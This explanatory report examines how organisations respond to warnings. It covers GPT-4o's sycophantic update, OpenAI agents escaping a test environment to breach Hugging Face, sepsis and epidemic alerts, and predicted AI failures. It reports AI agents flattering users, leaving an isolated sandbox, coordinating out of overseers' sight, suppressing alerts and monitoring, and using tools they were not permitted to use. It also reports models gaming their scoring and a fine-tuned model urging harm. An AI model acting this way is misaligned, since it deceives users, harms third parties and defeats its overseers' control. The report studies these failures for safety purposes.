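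Before a release, OpenAI ran automated tests of skills such as mathematics and coding. It also ran safety tests that could block a launch, but these tested mostly for ways a malicious user could do harm. In an A/B test, it gave the new model to a small group of users and looked at how they rated and used it. Experienced staff also talked with the model at length, in what they called "vibe checks".

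The automated tests generally looked good, and users in the A/B test seemed to like the update. But some expert testers said the model's behaviour felt slightly off. None of them explicitly identified sycophancy, and some were more concerned about a change in tone and style. OpenAI had to decide whether to hold back the update because of their unease alone. It released the update because users had responded well, and a week later it described that decision as "the wrong call".

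The measurements outweighed the testers' concerns partly because there were none to support those concerns. The release process included no test for sycophancy, although staff had been discussing the risk for a while and OpenAI's researchers were studying related problems, such as emotional reliance on the model.

The A/B test was also weaker evidence than it seemed. To train a model, OpenAI has it write answers, scores them, and adjusts the model to make high-scoring answers more likely. For this update, the company had added users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings to the scoring. People sometimes prefer answers that agree with them, and OpenAI thought its changes had together weakened the part of the scoring that kept sycophancy in check. The A/B test relied partly on the same kind of ratings. A model trained to please people will do well on such a test, so the good result was little reason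 to dismiss the testers' doubts. Robert Kehoe's early lead study had a similar flaw, because his comparison group had breathed the fumes too.

The testers' unease was still a weak warning. OpenAI had made five major updates to GPT-4o's personality and helpfulness in about a year, and it did not mention in its account how testers felt about the others. If they were uneasy about most of them, their unease was little evidence of a problem with this one. But OpenAI would have lost little by postponing the update for a few weeks, so by the *C*/*H* rule even a weak warning could justify a delay. OpenAI could have used the time to find out what was bothering the testers.

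By Sunday 27 April OpenAI could see that the model was misbehaving. It changed the model's standing instructions that night, and on Monday it began restoring the previous version, which took about a day. It then promised to add tests for sycophancy, let volunteers try some models before launch and announce even subtle updates. Most importantly, it promised to block a launch over problems such as deception or unreliability even if the only evidence was a tester's judgement and the measurements looked good. That lowers the standard of proof for testers, although OpenAI still decides whether they have met it.

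The people who approved the launch had the testers' comments, so this was mostly a warning *foreseen and set aside*, though the testers had reported a feeling rather than made a prediction.

Florida's attorney general, James Uthmeier, has made a much broader accusation. On 1 June 2026 he sued OpenAI and its chief executive, Sam Altman, over ChatGPT as a whole. In *Attorney General James Uthmeier Files First-in-the-Nation State-Led Lawsuit Against OpenAI*, he alleged that they had "ignored internal and external safety warnings" and put children at great risk. His *Complaint* (2026) also seeks to hold Altman personally liable. The April update does little to support these allegations, because the testers did not warn of anything so specific.

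Eight more states sued in October. Bernard and Hendrix (2026) noted in *Another Week of Lawsuits Piling Up at OpenAI* that these suits were coordinated and shared long identical passages, so they are not eight independent findings.

### The signals before the Hugging Face break-in

In July 2026 OpenAI was testing how well its AI agents, models that can run commands and work on a task by themselves, could find and exploit security flaws. The company intended them to stay in an isolated environment. They reached the internet instead, and between 11 and 13 July they broke into Hugging Face. OpenAI published a technical report on the incident in August, which is the source of most of these dates:

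| Date in 2026 | Signal | Who had it | Decision |
|---|---|---|---|
| 12–13 May | Agents in training start leaving messages for one another on a shared internal service | Nobody, as far as OpenAI reports | None |
| About 26 May | Agents use this "message board" and reach the internet without permission | An internal team | None reported |
| 27 June | A monitoring tool raises an alert, which responders trace to agents in a hacking test using the message board | Responders and on-call staff | The test need not stop |
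| 4–5 July | The agents' activity brings down the shared service, and responders find that someone has gained administrator-level control of it | Responders | OpenAI takes the service offline |
| 5–6 July | No new signal | Leaders are unaware of the message board | OpenAI makes repairs |
| 7 July | No new signal | | Hacking tests resume |
| 8–13 July | Agents reach the internet again and break into Hugging Face | Nobody at OpenAI | None |
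| 16–17 July | Hugging Face announces a break-in | OpenAI, as a customer | OpenAI asks whether its own data is affected |
| 19–20 July | Another alert leads OpenAI to evidence against its own agents | Responders, then company leaders | OpenAI stops the tests and informs Hugging Face |

More than six weeks before the break-in, an OpenAI team saw agents exchanging messages and reaching the internet. Responders came across the message board again two weeks before the break-in.

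OpenAI has not explained why the on-call staff let the test continue on 27 June. An alert may have seemed normal to them, because agents in a hacking test are bound to do things that look like hacking. If the staff knew that agents had been using the message board for weeks without visible harm, *normalisation of deviance* may also have contributed. They did not know that the agents had gained administrator-level control of the shared service on 26 June, because responders discovered that only on 5 July.

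The repairs of 5 and 6 July closed the weaknesses that responders had found, and OpenAI reported a flaw to the software's maker. But agents were back on the internet by a different route within about a day of the restart. OpenAI had treated the problem as a set of software flaws. Someone who knew that agents had spent eight weeks sharing what they learned might have realised that closing one route would not be enough. But OpenAI wrote that the message board and its significance were "not apparent to leaders responsible for incident detection and response".

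For those leaders, this was *institutional ignorance*. One team knew in May and responders knew in June, but the information did not reach the people in charge. Britain's agriculture ministry deliberately kept news of BSE from the health department, whereas nothing in OpenAI's account suggests that anyone hid the message board. The company seems to have lacked a clear rule about whom to tell, since it later promised to write one.

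The on-call staff, by contrast, had the warning on 27 June and let the test continue, so they foresaw the danger of agents moving around OpenAI's network and set it aside. The restart on 7 July is a mixed case because whoever approved it probably knew that agents had taken over an internal service, since that was why repairs were needed, but may not have known about the message board.

Missing the May signal did further damage because OpenAI kept training the model. The agents that set up a new message board on 8 July had trained during the weeks when the old one was in use. OpenAI later reviewed its training records and found that models had sometimes earned rewards after using tools they were not supposed to use, and that this kind of probing had increased during one training run. If someone had acted on what the team saw in May, the model might have learned less of this behaviour.

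A warning had also come from outside OpenAI, when ExploitGym's creators suggested that some of the hacking test's tasks might be impossible. OpenAI investigated this after the break-in and found that no model had ever solved 198 of the 898 tasks. These made up 93% of the tasks that agents discussed on the message board, so an unsolved task was about 47 times as likely to come up there as a solved one. OpenAI could have left out the unsolved tasks, but some may have been very hard rather than impossible, and a test of a model's limits needs hard tasks.

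The evidence about May and June comes almost entirely from OpenAI. Two independent groups, METR, which evaluates AI models, and Redwood Research, which works on AI safety, also investigated, without payment from the company. *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Greenblatt, 2026) reports that about 1,200 agents used the message board and 700 joined the attack. But the investigation did not examine how OpenAI had responded, and it covered only 7 to 13 July, the period that OpenAI had defined. That period began on the day the tests resumed, after the most useful warnings.

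OpenAI had a reason to describe the early signals as missed rather than ignored. Alabama's attorney general had subpoenaed the company that same week, Axios reported in *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026). OpenAI's account is still fairly credible because it includes the 27 June decision, which a company trying only to protect itself would have preferred to leave out.

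### Whether the attack was foreseeable

OpenAI wrote that, "with the benefit of hindsight", some early signals "could have triggered an earlier response". California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, was much harsher when he sued the company on 16 November. His *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief* calls the attack "entirely foreseeable" because, it says, OpenAI had tested models it knew to be dangerous in a flawed environment without proper oversight. It also alleges that the company "ignored or missed signs" that its agents had escaped.

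Bonta wants a judge to order OpenAI to change its practices and give up any profits from them (Boone, 2026, *California sues OpenAI, seeking court-ordered changes after the Hugging Face hack*). He is also seeking civil penalties of $2,500 per violation (Smalley, 2026, *California sues OpenAI for Hugging Face and other incidents*).

OpenAI's spokesman, Drew Pusateri, responded that the suit appeared to single out the company over a challenge that every major AI laboratory had identified. He also said OpenAI had published detailed reports and strengthened its safeguards. He has a point about other companies, since Axios reported that Anthropic and Meta had also disclosed that their models hacked real systems during testing. But that does not explain why OpenAI's staff let the test continue on 27 June.

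As with TEPCO, relying on what people knew before the event limits hindsight bias. By 7 July, OpenAI's staff had seen agents reach the internet without permission and had found an internal service under someone else's control. That evidence made another escape clearly foreseeable.

It was much harder to foresee that hundreds of agents would cooperate to attack another company. One of the outside investigators titled an essay about it *The Hugging Face attack surprised me*. Agents had given a hint in May by using login credentials that Hugging Face users had accidentally exposed online, but OpenAI does not report that anyone noticed this at the time. The attack itself was therefore not "entirely foreseeable". OpenAI's remark about hindsight is still too mild, because its staff could see at the time that agents were getting out.

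Many earlier escapes would strengthen California's case. According to the complaint, OpenAI told Bonta's office that it had lost control of its agents more than 80 times during testing. Bonta called the attack "only one of 80 known incidents" (The Straits Times, *California sues OpenAI over Hugging Face hack*, 2026). If most of the incidents happened before July, OpenAI had ample warning, but later ones would show only that it had not solved the problem. In the complaint, California accuses OpenAI of refusing to provide details of the incidents.

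California and OpenAI also differ on how OpenAI found out about the break-in. The California Attorney General wrote that OpenAI claims to have learned of its loss of control only when Hugging Face informed it. In OpenAI's report, an internal alert on 19 July started the investigation, and OpenAI contacted Hugging Face the next day. Hugging Face then confirmed that both companies had found the same stolen credentials. Either way, OpenAI did not know about the break-in until about a week after it happened. Forlini (2026) presented this delay as one of the main findings in *OpenAI, independent firms publish reports on rogue AI attack on Hugging Face*.

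Acting would have cost OpenAI much less than closing a nuclear plant would have cost TEPCO, because OpenAI only had to pause a test that it could restart at any time. Suppose a week's pause would have cost a hundredth as much as the break-in. By the *C*/*H* rule, pausing was worthwhile if it had more than a 1% chance of preventing the break-in. But a pause alone would not have prevented the break-in. The tests did stop for repairs in early July, and the break-in still happened because the people making the repairs did not understand the problem.

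OpenAI has since extended its monitoring of models' written reasoning to research tests, and aims to notify staff within 30 minutes of finding something worrying. If the teams on call cannot establish within 30 minutes that a severe alert is false, OpenAI expects them to pause the activity. Staff would therefore now need a reason to continue a test like the one on 27 June, rather than a reason to stop it. De M. Touart asked for much the same reversal for leaded petrol in 1925.

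OpenAI believes this system would have alerted its security team more than a day before the break-in. That is plausible, but designing an alarm for an incident one has already studied is easier than designing one for an incident that hasn't happened yet. The rule also depends on the monitors working. Boone reported that, in the lawsuit, Bonta pointed out that OpenAI had disclosed in October that agents inside the company were able to suppress alerts and disable monitoring.

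### Three dismissals

In the autumn OpenAI dismissed three safety researchers, Tomek Korbak, Jasmine Wang and Mikita Balesni. Tech Times UK reported the dismissals on 2 October in *OpenAI Fires Three Researchers Over Alleged Sharing of Sensitive Information* (2026), and OpenAI publicly defended its decision a week later. Chan (2026) gives both sides in an Associated Press report, *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks*.

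OpenAI called the matter a "breach of trust" and said the dismissals "were not about safety concerns or speaking out". It said an investigation had found that the three "violated clear policies on handling sensitive information", but it did not give details.

The researchers accused the company of putting its corporate interests before safety. Korbak wrote that he was told the reason was how he had communicated with METR, which OpenAI had brought in to investigate the break-in. He said that talking to METR was his job. Balesni had been working with other companies on preserving the ability to monitor AI models. According to the researchers' open letter to OpenAI's safety oversight groups, he had taken care to remove sensitive details from material before sharing it.

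The two accounts are partly compatible. OpenAI says the researchers mishandled information, and Korbak's account also concerns his exchanges with an outside group. To tell whether OpenAI was protecting legitimate secrets or using confidentiality as a pretext for getting rid of critics, an investigator would need to know what the researchers shared, what the policy allowed and how OpenAI had treated similar breaches by other staff. None of that is public. Neither side says that the three had warned about the agents before July, so the dismissals are not evidence that OpenAI punished anyone for raising the early signals.

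The dismissals could still discourage future warnings. The letter expressed the fear that OpenAI's communications about them had already made staff less willing to disagree openly about safety. *Fired OpenAI safety researchers dispute their dismissals in open letter* (Dent, 2026) also highlighted this effect. Even if OpenAI was right about the breach, employees who see colleagues lose their jobs after dealing with an outside evaluator, without learning exactly what those colleagues did wrong, have a reason to tell evaluators less.

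### Legal protection for AI staff

California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, protects AI employees who raise warnings if their job is to assess, manage or address the risk of critical safety incidents. Their employer may not retaliate if they have reasonable cause to believe that its activities pose a specific and substantial danger to the public from a catastrophic risk, or that it has broken SB 53. A catastrophic risk is one that could contribute to killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people, or to over $1 billion in damage, in a single incident.

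Large developers must also provide an anonymous internal channel for such reports and send monthly updates to the person who made the report. If an employee shows that a protected report contributed to a dismissal, the company must then meet a higher standard of proof than the employee did, showing by clear and convincing evidence that it would have dismissed the employee anyway.

SB 53's protection depends on whom the employee tells. It covers reports to the state attorney general, to federal authorities, and to managers or certain colleagues with the power to investigate. It does not list outside evaluators such as METR. If OpenAI did dismiss Korbak over his communications with METR, the law would probably not protect those communications.

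Other employees can rely on California's general whistleblower law, which protects anyone who reports to a government agency or a superior what they reasonably believe is a breach of the law. In the European Union, whistleblower rules have covered breaches of the AI Act since August 2026. But a danger can be serious without being illegal or catastrophic, and even the break-in fell below SB 53's threshold for reporting. An employee who had told the attorney general in June that agents were reaching the internet could not have been sure of protection.

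Better protection for people who raise concerns would probably not have changed either outcome. The testers in 2025 spoke up, and the company considered what they said. Nothing suggests that anyone silenced the team that saw the agents' messages in May 2026. That team needed a rule requiring it to tell the people responsible for security, and requiring those people to investigate.

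## Whether people act on warnings that AI systems produce

The alert at OpenAI on 27 June 2026 came from a monitoring tool, and the staff who received it let the test continue. People also use software to detect epidemics, patients about to become dangerously ill, and flaws in programs and cryptography. Those fields have a longer record of how people respond to its warnings.

### The pneumonia in Wuhan

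At 11.12 p.m. on 30 December 2019, HealthMap, an automated system at Boston Children's Hospital that scans news and social media for signs of disease, sent an alert about unidentified pneumonia in Wuhan, China. The Associated Press called this the first public alert outside China about the new coronavirus. According to the Pulitzer Center, the alert was a single line mentioning seven people in critical condition, with an urgency rating of three out of five. HealthMap's researchers took days to recognise the alert's importance.

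Marjorie Pollack, an epidemiologist in New York and deputy editor of ProMED, an email service on outbreaks, had started work on her own warning four hours earlier. A contact had sent her a Chinese social media post about a notice from Wuhan's health agency. It reminded her of the beginning of the 2003 SARS epidemic, and she, unlike HealthMap's software, understood what the news might mean. ProMED's *Undiagnosed pneumonia* (2019) went out less than an hour after HealthMap's alert, with more detail and a request for information.

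BlueDot, a Toronto company, warned its clients five days before the World Health Organization issued its public notice, according to Harvard Public Health. Little is known about what those clients did.

Canada's response is much better documented. Its Global Public Health Intelligence Network (GPHIN) combines software with human analysts. CJME reported that the software collects more than 7,000 articles a day and filters out about half, and analysts read the rest. On the evening of 30 December the analyst on duty noticed the pneumonia. The next day's report, which goes to about 500 Canadian officials, linked to an article about it. By 1 January the heads of the Public Health Agency had told senior officials across the government, and on 2 January the Chief Public Health Officer emailed her provincial counterparts.

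However, GPHIN never issued an alert about Wuhan. An alert is a stronger form of warning that also goes to 520 subscribers abroad. The Auditor General of Canada's *Pandemic Preparedness, Surveillance, and Border Control Measures* (2021) found that since 2018 analysts had needed senior managers' approval to send one. GPHIN issued 21 to 61 alerts a year from 2015 to 2018, but only one in 2019 and one in 2020. Agency officials said an alert about Wuhan was unnecessary because other sources had already spread the news. The Auditor General, Karen Hogan, told a parliamentary committee that people standing outside a burning house hardly care whether the smoke detector is going off, according to openparliament.ca.

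By 2 January, Canadian officials already knew most of what an alert would have told them. The more serious failure was in how the agency assessed the risk afterwards. Between January and mid-March it prepared five rapid risk assessments, and the first four rated the virus's impact as low. The agency was still testing the method, which described an outbreak at one moment and did not estimate the chance of a pandemic. The agency's own guidance called for a forward-looking assessment, but it never prepared one. The minutes of the two main response committees show little discussion of the low rating. The agency raised the rating on 16 March, four days after provincial officials had called for aggressive measures. Canada had 401 confirmed cases by then.

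Bloodworth, Breton and Gully (2021), in *Global Public Health Intelligence Network (GPHIN) Independent Review Panel Final Report*, saw no evidence that GPHIN could have detected the outbreak earlier, but found that it was poorly connected to the people who assessed risk and that responsibilities were not always clear. The Government of Canada's *Question Period Note* calls the response swift. That is fair for the first days of January, when officials only had to pass on the news and watch more closely. It is much less fair for the following ten weeks, although the government began screening travellers from Wuhan at three airports on 22 January.

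Hong Kong's health department began enhanced surveillance on 31 December and wrote to the city's doctors on 3 January, in a letter that ProMED (2020) reproduced. Hong Kong had suffered badly from SARS and was following events in Wuhan directly, so its quick response is not evidence that automated alerts work.

### Sepsis alerts and alert fatigue

Sepsis occurs when the body's response to an infection damages its own organs. It kills quickly, and early antibiotics help, so many hospitals use software that searches patients' records for early signs. One of the most widely used programs comes from Epic, an American medical records software company.

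In 2021 outside researchers published an evaluation of Epic's sepsis model covering 38,455 hospital stays. *Systems Bioengineering of Septic Shock Metabolism*, a later review, reports that the model flagged 33% of the patients who developed sepsis (its sensitivity) and wrongly flagged 17% of those who did not (a specificity of 83%). Only 12% of the patients it flagged had sepsis.

The last figure is so low because sepsis is uncommon. The three percentages imply that about 65 in every 1,000 patients had it. Among them, the model would correctly flag about 21 of the 65 with sepsis and wrongly flag about 159 of the 935 without it. Staff would receive alerts for 180 patients and still have to find the other 44 cases without help.

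People who receive many alerts, most of them false or unhelpful, tend to respond more slowly or stop responding, which is called *alert fatigue*. *Quantification of Sepsis Model Alerts in 24 US Hospitals* reports that the University of Michigan paused Epic's sepsis alerts in April 2020 after nurses complained of too many. *When the algorithm passes the test but fails the patient* reports that staff at another large health system acknowledged only 13% of the alerts in 2023. Many of Epic's correct alerts also came too late to be useful, because the model was partly detecting that doctors already suspected sepsis. It reportedly identified high-risk patients in 87% of cases, but in only 53% when researchers excluded everything recorded after a doctor had ordered a blood culture.

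Ignoring such alerts may be reasonable, because staff have other patients and the time spent checking adds up. Under the *C*/*H* rule, a 12% chance of sepsis easily justifies a few minutes at the bedside. But if each check takes ten minutes, nurses spend about 83 minutes checking for every real case when 12% of alerts are right, and about 26 minutes when 38% are.

The higher figure comes from the Targeted Real-time Early Warning System (TREWS), which researchers at Johns Hopkins University developed with nurses and intensive-care doctors. *Human–machine teaming is key to AI adoption* summarises two years of its use in five hospitals. The system screened 469,419 hospital visits and generated 31,591 alerts. Clinicians entered an evaluation for 89% of them, and for 73% within three hours. They confirmed sepsis in 38% of the cases they evaluated, and the system caught 82% of all sepsis cases.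 After clinicians complained about earlier versions, the developers changed the system to send an alert only after a sign of organ trouble, which shortens the warning time but reduces false alarms.

In 2022 Adams and colleagues compared death rates among 6,877 patients with sepsis whom the AI system TREWS had flagged. The adjusted death rate was 3.3 percentage points lower among patients whose alert a clinician confirmed within three hours (95% confidence interval 1.7 to 5.1). But the study did not randomise how quickly clinicians responded. They may have responded faster on well-staffed wards, or to patients whose sepsis was easier to recognise and treat, and either could account for part of the difference.

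The two systems' accuracy figures are not strictly comparable either, because seeing TREWS's alerts may have influenced the diagnoses of the clinicians who confirmed those alerts. The difference between 89% and 13% is too large to dismiss, but it could reflect training and management as well as the share of false alarms.

Randomised trials give better evidence that alerts can help. In a Thai trial, 68% of patients with sepsis received antibiotics within an hour of arrival when staff had a machine-learning alert, compared with about 60% when they did not, according to *Advances in Data-Driven Early Warning Systems for Sepsis Recognition and Intervention*. Arabi and colleagues (2024) introduced an electronic alert to wards in five Saudi hospitals in random order and found about 15% fewer deaths within 90 days. Their alert used a simple clinical rule instead of machine learning, so even a simple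 warning system can save lives. *Sepsis Alert Systems, Mortality, and Adherence in Emergency Departments* pooled 18 studies and found a 19% lower risk of death with alerts, though the alerts may not have caused the difference.

Epic later released a second version of its model. *Multicenter Prospective Validation of an Updated Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model* tested it on 227,091 hospital stays and found that it ranked patients by risk better than the first version but still produced many false alarms. In another evaluation, *Patient Versus Prediction-Level Evaluation of a Dynamic Clinical Prediction Model of Sepsis*, 14.5% of flagged patients developed sepsis. But the model recalculates each patient's risk repeatedly, and counting every prediction separately gave about 24 false alerts for each true one. Hospitals can avoid many of these false alerts by silencing repeat alerts about the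 same patient.

### The attack on HAWK

A digital signature lets a computer verify who sent a message. The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) is running a competition for signature schemes that would remain secure against quantum computers. One candidate, HAWK, had survived two rounds of expert review when Anthropic's *Discovering cryptographic weaknesses with Claude* (2026) reported a much better attack on it on 28 July 2026. The company's Claude Mythos Preview model found the attack in about 60 hours, working with one researcher who did not specialize in this kind of cryptography. HAWK's designers withdrew it the next day, and NIST's *Round 3 Additional Signatures* now marks it as withdrawn.

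HAWK's security depends on a lattice, a regular grid of points in a space with hundreds of dimensions. The public key is a disguised version of the lattice, and the secret key undoes the disguise. Van Gent and Pulles (2025) had proved that an attacker who knew a certain kind of extra symmetry in the lattice could reduce their task to a problem at most half the size. They did not know of such a symmetry, but Mythos Preview found one. Van Gent later said in Leiden University's *AI helps uncover weakness in cryptographic method of Leiden researchers* (2026) that only one modest step had been missing.

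The Hacker News (2026) gives the estimated work needed to recover a key before and after the discovery:

| Version of HAWK | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| HAWK-256, a small version published as a target for attackers | 2⁶⁴ | 2³⁸ |
| HAWK-512 | 2¹⁵⁰ | 2¹⁰⁸ |
| HAWK-1024 | 2²⁸⁸ | 2¹⁸² |

The two larger versions, which the designers had proposed for actual use, are still far too hard for any attacker to break. But Anthropic released a program that anyone can run to test the attack on HAWK-256. It recovers a key in under four hours on a large server, then signs a message with that key and checks the signature with the competition's reference software.

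Anthropic had shared the attack with HAWK's designers in June, so they had had weeks to study it before the overnight withdrawal. They also had little reason to keep defending the scheme. Doubling the key size would have restored the security, but HAWK's main attraction was its efficiency, and the larger version could not have competed. Since nobody was using HAWK yet, no company had to replace any software. The designers lost a project that had taken them years, but one of them, Léo Ducas, said they had knowingly taken a risk by pushing the design so far.

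A month earlier, human researchers had given a warning about HAWK that turned out to be mistaken. On 25 June Nelson, Limbrey and colleagues (2026) published an attack that would have been far more damaging, because its running time would have grown only moderately as the keys got longer. The attack depended on four plausible assumptions that they had not tested, and they did not claim to have broken HAWK. Saarinen tested the method with the help of AI models, as he describes in *On AI & Cryptanalysis* (2026). It worked in 17 of 2,467 attempts on a toy version of HAWK and in none of 51 attempts on a version twice the size. He published his refutation on 5 July, and Nelson and colleagues acknowledged the mistake. HAWK stayed in the competition until its designers had an attack that worked.

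The cryptographers gave more weight to the machine's warning than to the human one because the machine's came with better evidence. On the same day, Anthropic announced a second result that was much harder to check, a faster attack on a weakened version of AES, the cipher that protects most internet traffic. Nobody can run this attack, because it requires the victim to encrypt about 2¹⁰⁵ messages chosen by the attacker. The model found it in about a week, and two researchers then needed nearly a month to become confident that it was correct.

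The cryptographer Matthew Green argued in Cryptography Engineering (2026) that checking results was now the bottleneck, because models are even better at producing results that look real than at producing real ones. Computer-checked proofs can help, but an expert still has to check that they prove the right statement.

### Flaws in software

Most software flaws that AI finds are in programs people already use, and developers receive far more reports of them. Curl, a free program for transferring data, runs on billions of devices. Its lead developer, Daniel Stenberg, used to pay people who reported security flaws. More than 15% of the reports once described a real vulnerability, but in 2025 fewer than 5% did, and many of the worthless ones were plausible text from chatbots. Volunteers had to spend time disproving each false report, though it had taken the sender almost no time to produce.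 Stenberg stopped the payments at the end of January 2026.

AI-assisted reports then became much more accurate, but this left maintainers with many more valid reports to handle. Willy Tarreau, who helps handle security reports for Linux, wrote in spring 2026 that the team was receiving five to ten reports a day, up from two or three a week about two years earlier. Most were correct, and the team had brought in more maintainers to help.

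In April 2026 Anthropic announced that more than 99% of the software flaws its model Mythos Preview had found were still unpatched. This does not show that maintainers were ignoring warnings, because the figure was early and people had to check each report before sending it. But in July Anthropic wrote that the people who sort, verify and repair flaws were struggling to keep up. Maintainers believe the reports but have more correct warnings than they have time to act on, which makes the problem different from alert fatigue. A better model would only make the queue longer unless it could also write repairs that maintainers trusted.

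### Whether people distrust advice from machines

Psychologists have tested whether people discount advice because it comes from a machine. In *Algorithm Aversion* (2015), Dietvorst, Simmons and Massey let volunteers choose whether their pay would depend on a statistical model's forecasts or on a person's, often their own. Volunteers who had watched the model make forecasts were less likely to choose it, even if they had seen it do better than the person. They lost confidence in the model faster than in a human who made the same mistakes. The term *algorithm aversion* now refers to this reluctance to use an algorithm that performs better than people.

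In *Algorithm Appreciation* (2019), Logg, Minson and Moore found that people relied more on advice when they were told it came from an algorithm than when they were told it came from other people. In one experiment, 202 people guessed someone's weight from a photograph, saw a piece of advice and could then change their guess. Everyone saw the same advice, but some were told it came from an algorithm and others that it came from people. On average, the first group moved their guesses 45% of the way towards the advice, and the second group moved theirs 30% of the way.

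The two findings are compatible, because the volunteers in Dietvorst and colleagues' study had seen the algorithm make mistakes and those in Logg and colleagues' study had not. People may start out trusting a machine and stop when they see it fail, as also seems to happen with sepsis alerts. A little control helps restore that trust. When Dietvorst and colleagues offered the choice again in 2018, a little under half of the volunteers chose a model whose forecasts they had to accept unchanged, but about 70% chose it when they could adjust each forecast slightly.

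*AI Aversion or Appreciation?* (Qin et al., 2025) combined 163 studies and found that people tend to prefer AI when they think it is more capable than a person and the task does not need to be tailored to an individual. This would make doctors less likely to accept an AI's sepsis alert, since they see each patient as a special case. It would make people more likely to accept an attack on a cipher that an AI found, since the attack works or fails regardless of who tries it.

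These experiments measured how people use advice they were about to receive anyway. An alarm interrupts people who are doing something else and signals that they should act, so they may well respond to it differently.

### Which warnings get a response

| Warning | How people could check it | Share that proved right | Cost of acting | Who had to answer | What happened |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wuhan pneumonia, Canada | Only by waiting for more cases or asking China | Unknown | Low for inquiries, very high for closing borders | Unclear | Inquiries within days, but a low risk rating until 16 March |
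| Epic's sepsis alerts | Examine the patient | 12% in 2021 | Minutes each, but many alerts | Ward staff | Staff at one health system acknowledged 13% |
| TREWS's sepsis alerts | Examine the patient | 38% of those evaluated | Minutes each | Clinicians, who entered an evaluation | Clinicians evaluated 89% |
| Attack on HAWK | Run the program | A single warning, which was right | Low, as nobody used HAWK | The designers | They withdrew it the day after publication |
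| Flaw reports to curl | Study the code | Under 5% in 2025 | Hours of volunteers' time | A few maintainers | They stopped paying for reports |

A warning seems most likely to get a response when it is easy to check and act on, comes from a source with few false alarms, and goes to someone who has to answer it. HAWK had all these advantages, so it cannot show which mattered most. The failed attack of June isolates one of them fairly well, because it involved the same scheme and designers and differed mainly in whether anyone could make it work.

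The sepsis systems are the best evidence on false alarms, since staff could check both kinds of alert in the same way. But reducing false alarms can also make warnings later or less frequent. TREWS's developers accepted shorter warning times in exchange for fewer false alarms. Canada's health agency went from dozens of alerts a year to one after it required senior approval, which is too few to provide early warning.

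Someone has to be responsible for answering a warning, but they also have to address the right question. OpenAI's staff looked into the alert of 27 June, and Canadian officials discussed the virus every day from 15 January. But Canada's risk assessors were describing the present outbreak when they needed to estimate what might come next.

The evidence is thinnest for the most powerful people. The sepsis studies cover nurses and doctors, and most of the experiments used volunteers making low-stakes guesses. Logg and colleagues came closest to senior officials by testing national security professionals, who gave an algorithm's advice less weight than ordinary people did and made less accurate forecasts as a result. None of these experiments tested ministers, heads of agencies or chief executives. The Canadian audit is valuable because it drew on the minutes of senior committees, but it covers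 only one country and one outbreak. Those officials were also reacting to news they had heard from human sources, so the audit cannot show how they would have responded to a warning from software alone.

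## Which AI failures were predicted and which were not

The attack on Hugging Face was only partly foreseeable, and the same may be true of other AI failures. The fair way to test this is to compare the failures with predictions researchers wrote beforehand, which limits hindsight bias.

### The list of 2016

In 2016, the most celebrated AI systems played Go and video games. That year, in *Concrete Problems in AI Safety*, Amodei, Olah and colleagues described five kinds of accident they expected to matter more as AI advanced. They illustrated each with an imaginary office-cleaning robot.

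| Problem | What the robot might do | Later case |
|---|---|---|
| Reward hacking | Close its eyes so that it sees no mess | Models tamper with their tests, by 2025 |
| Weak oversight | Please the user instead of cleaning properly | GPT-4o flatters its users, April 2025 |
| Side effects | Knock over a vase that is in its way | Agents bring down a shared service at OpenAI, July 2026 |
| Distributional shift | Use harsh factory cleaning methods in an office | Safety training for chats fails to carry over to other work, in a 2025 experiment |
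| Unsafe exploration | Try a wet mop on an electrical socket | OpenAI's agents reach the internet, May 2026 |

"Concrete Problems in AI Safety" (2016) listed research problems without dates or probabilities, so later evidence could hardly prove the list wrong. But it did make one testable prediction, that reward hacking, in which a system scores well without doing the task, would become more common as agents and their environments grew more complex. This was an extrapolation, since game-playing agents were already exploiting glitches to win.

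By 2025 leading models were cheating in tests of programming and AI research. METR's *Recent Frontier Models Are Reward Hacking* (2025) describes a test in which OpenAI's model o3 was asked to write a fast program. The model's program looked up the correct answer, which the scoring software had already calculated, and interfered with the timing so that it seemed to take almost no time. o3 cheated in 0.7% of runs on one set of tasks, and more than 43 times as often on another set where it could read all the scoring code.

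"Concrete Problems in AI Safety" (2016) described an agent that treats a flaw in its scoring as part of how the world works. o3 understood what people wanted better than that agent would. When METR asked it ten times whether its plan for the fast program fitted the user's intentions, it answered no every time. On another task, telling the model not to cheat made almost no difference. The paper was right about the behaviour, but its description did not fit a model that can understand its designers' wishes and still ignore them.

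It is less clear that reward hacking grows with complexity. *Reward Hacking Benchmark* (2026) found cheating rates from 0% to 13.9% across models. DeepSeek-R1-Zero had the highest rate, while a sibling model without the same reinforcement learning (training by trial and error for a score) had a rate of 0.6%, according to *EvalSafetyGap* (2026). That fits the 2016 view that reinforcement learning would make research on reward hacking more urgent. But Claude Opus 4.5, one of the most capable models in the comparison, never cheated. Its successor, Opus 4.6, tried to cheat in about 80% of attempts at one very hard programming task, according to 80,000 Hours' *Landmark new METR report*. The rates depend too heavily on the task to show a trend.

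The forecast about oversight came true almost exactly. Amodei and colleagues worried that developers would train AI on signals that are easy to collect, such as whether the user seems happy, because checking the work properly takes too long. OpenAI trained GPT-4o partly on such a signal, users' thumbs-up ratings, and this helped to make the model flatter them.

Unsafe exploration took a different form from the one Amodei and colleagues feared in 2016, when they worried that a system learning by trial and error would crash a helicopter or damage an industrial plant. Such accidents have not become a prominent problem, partly because developers train their leading models mostly on text and in simulated environments. Simulation was one of the remedies they had proposed. But in May 2026, OpenAI agents exploring computer networks reached the internet when the barrier around their simulated environment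 failed.

These warnings certainly reached the companies concerned. Researchers at Google, OpenAI and two universities wrote "Concrete Problems in AI Safety" in 2016, and one of them, Dario Amodei, now runs Anthropic, so ignorance at these companies explains little here. But one good list does not show that such forecasts are usually right, since people remember this one partly because it held up.

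### Emergent misalignment

In February 2025, Jan Betley and colleagues at Truthful AI, a nonprofit research group, published a result unlike anything on the 2016 list. They had been studying whether models can describe their own habits. They gave GPT-4o a little extra training (fine-tuning) on 6,000 requests for code, each followed by an answer with a security flaw. Nothing in the examples mentioned the flaws.

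As expected, the model then wrote insecure code. But when the researchers asked it to rate its own alignment with human values, it gave itself 40 out of 100, so they asked it questions unrelated to code. The model answered that AIs should enslave humans. When a user complained about her husband, it suggested giving him muffins laced with antifreeze.

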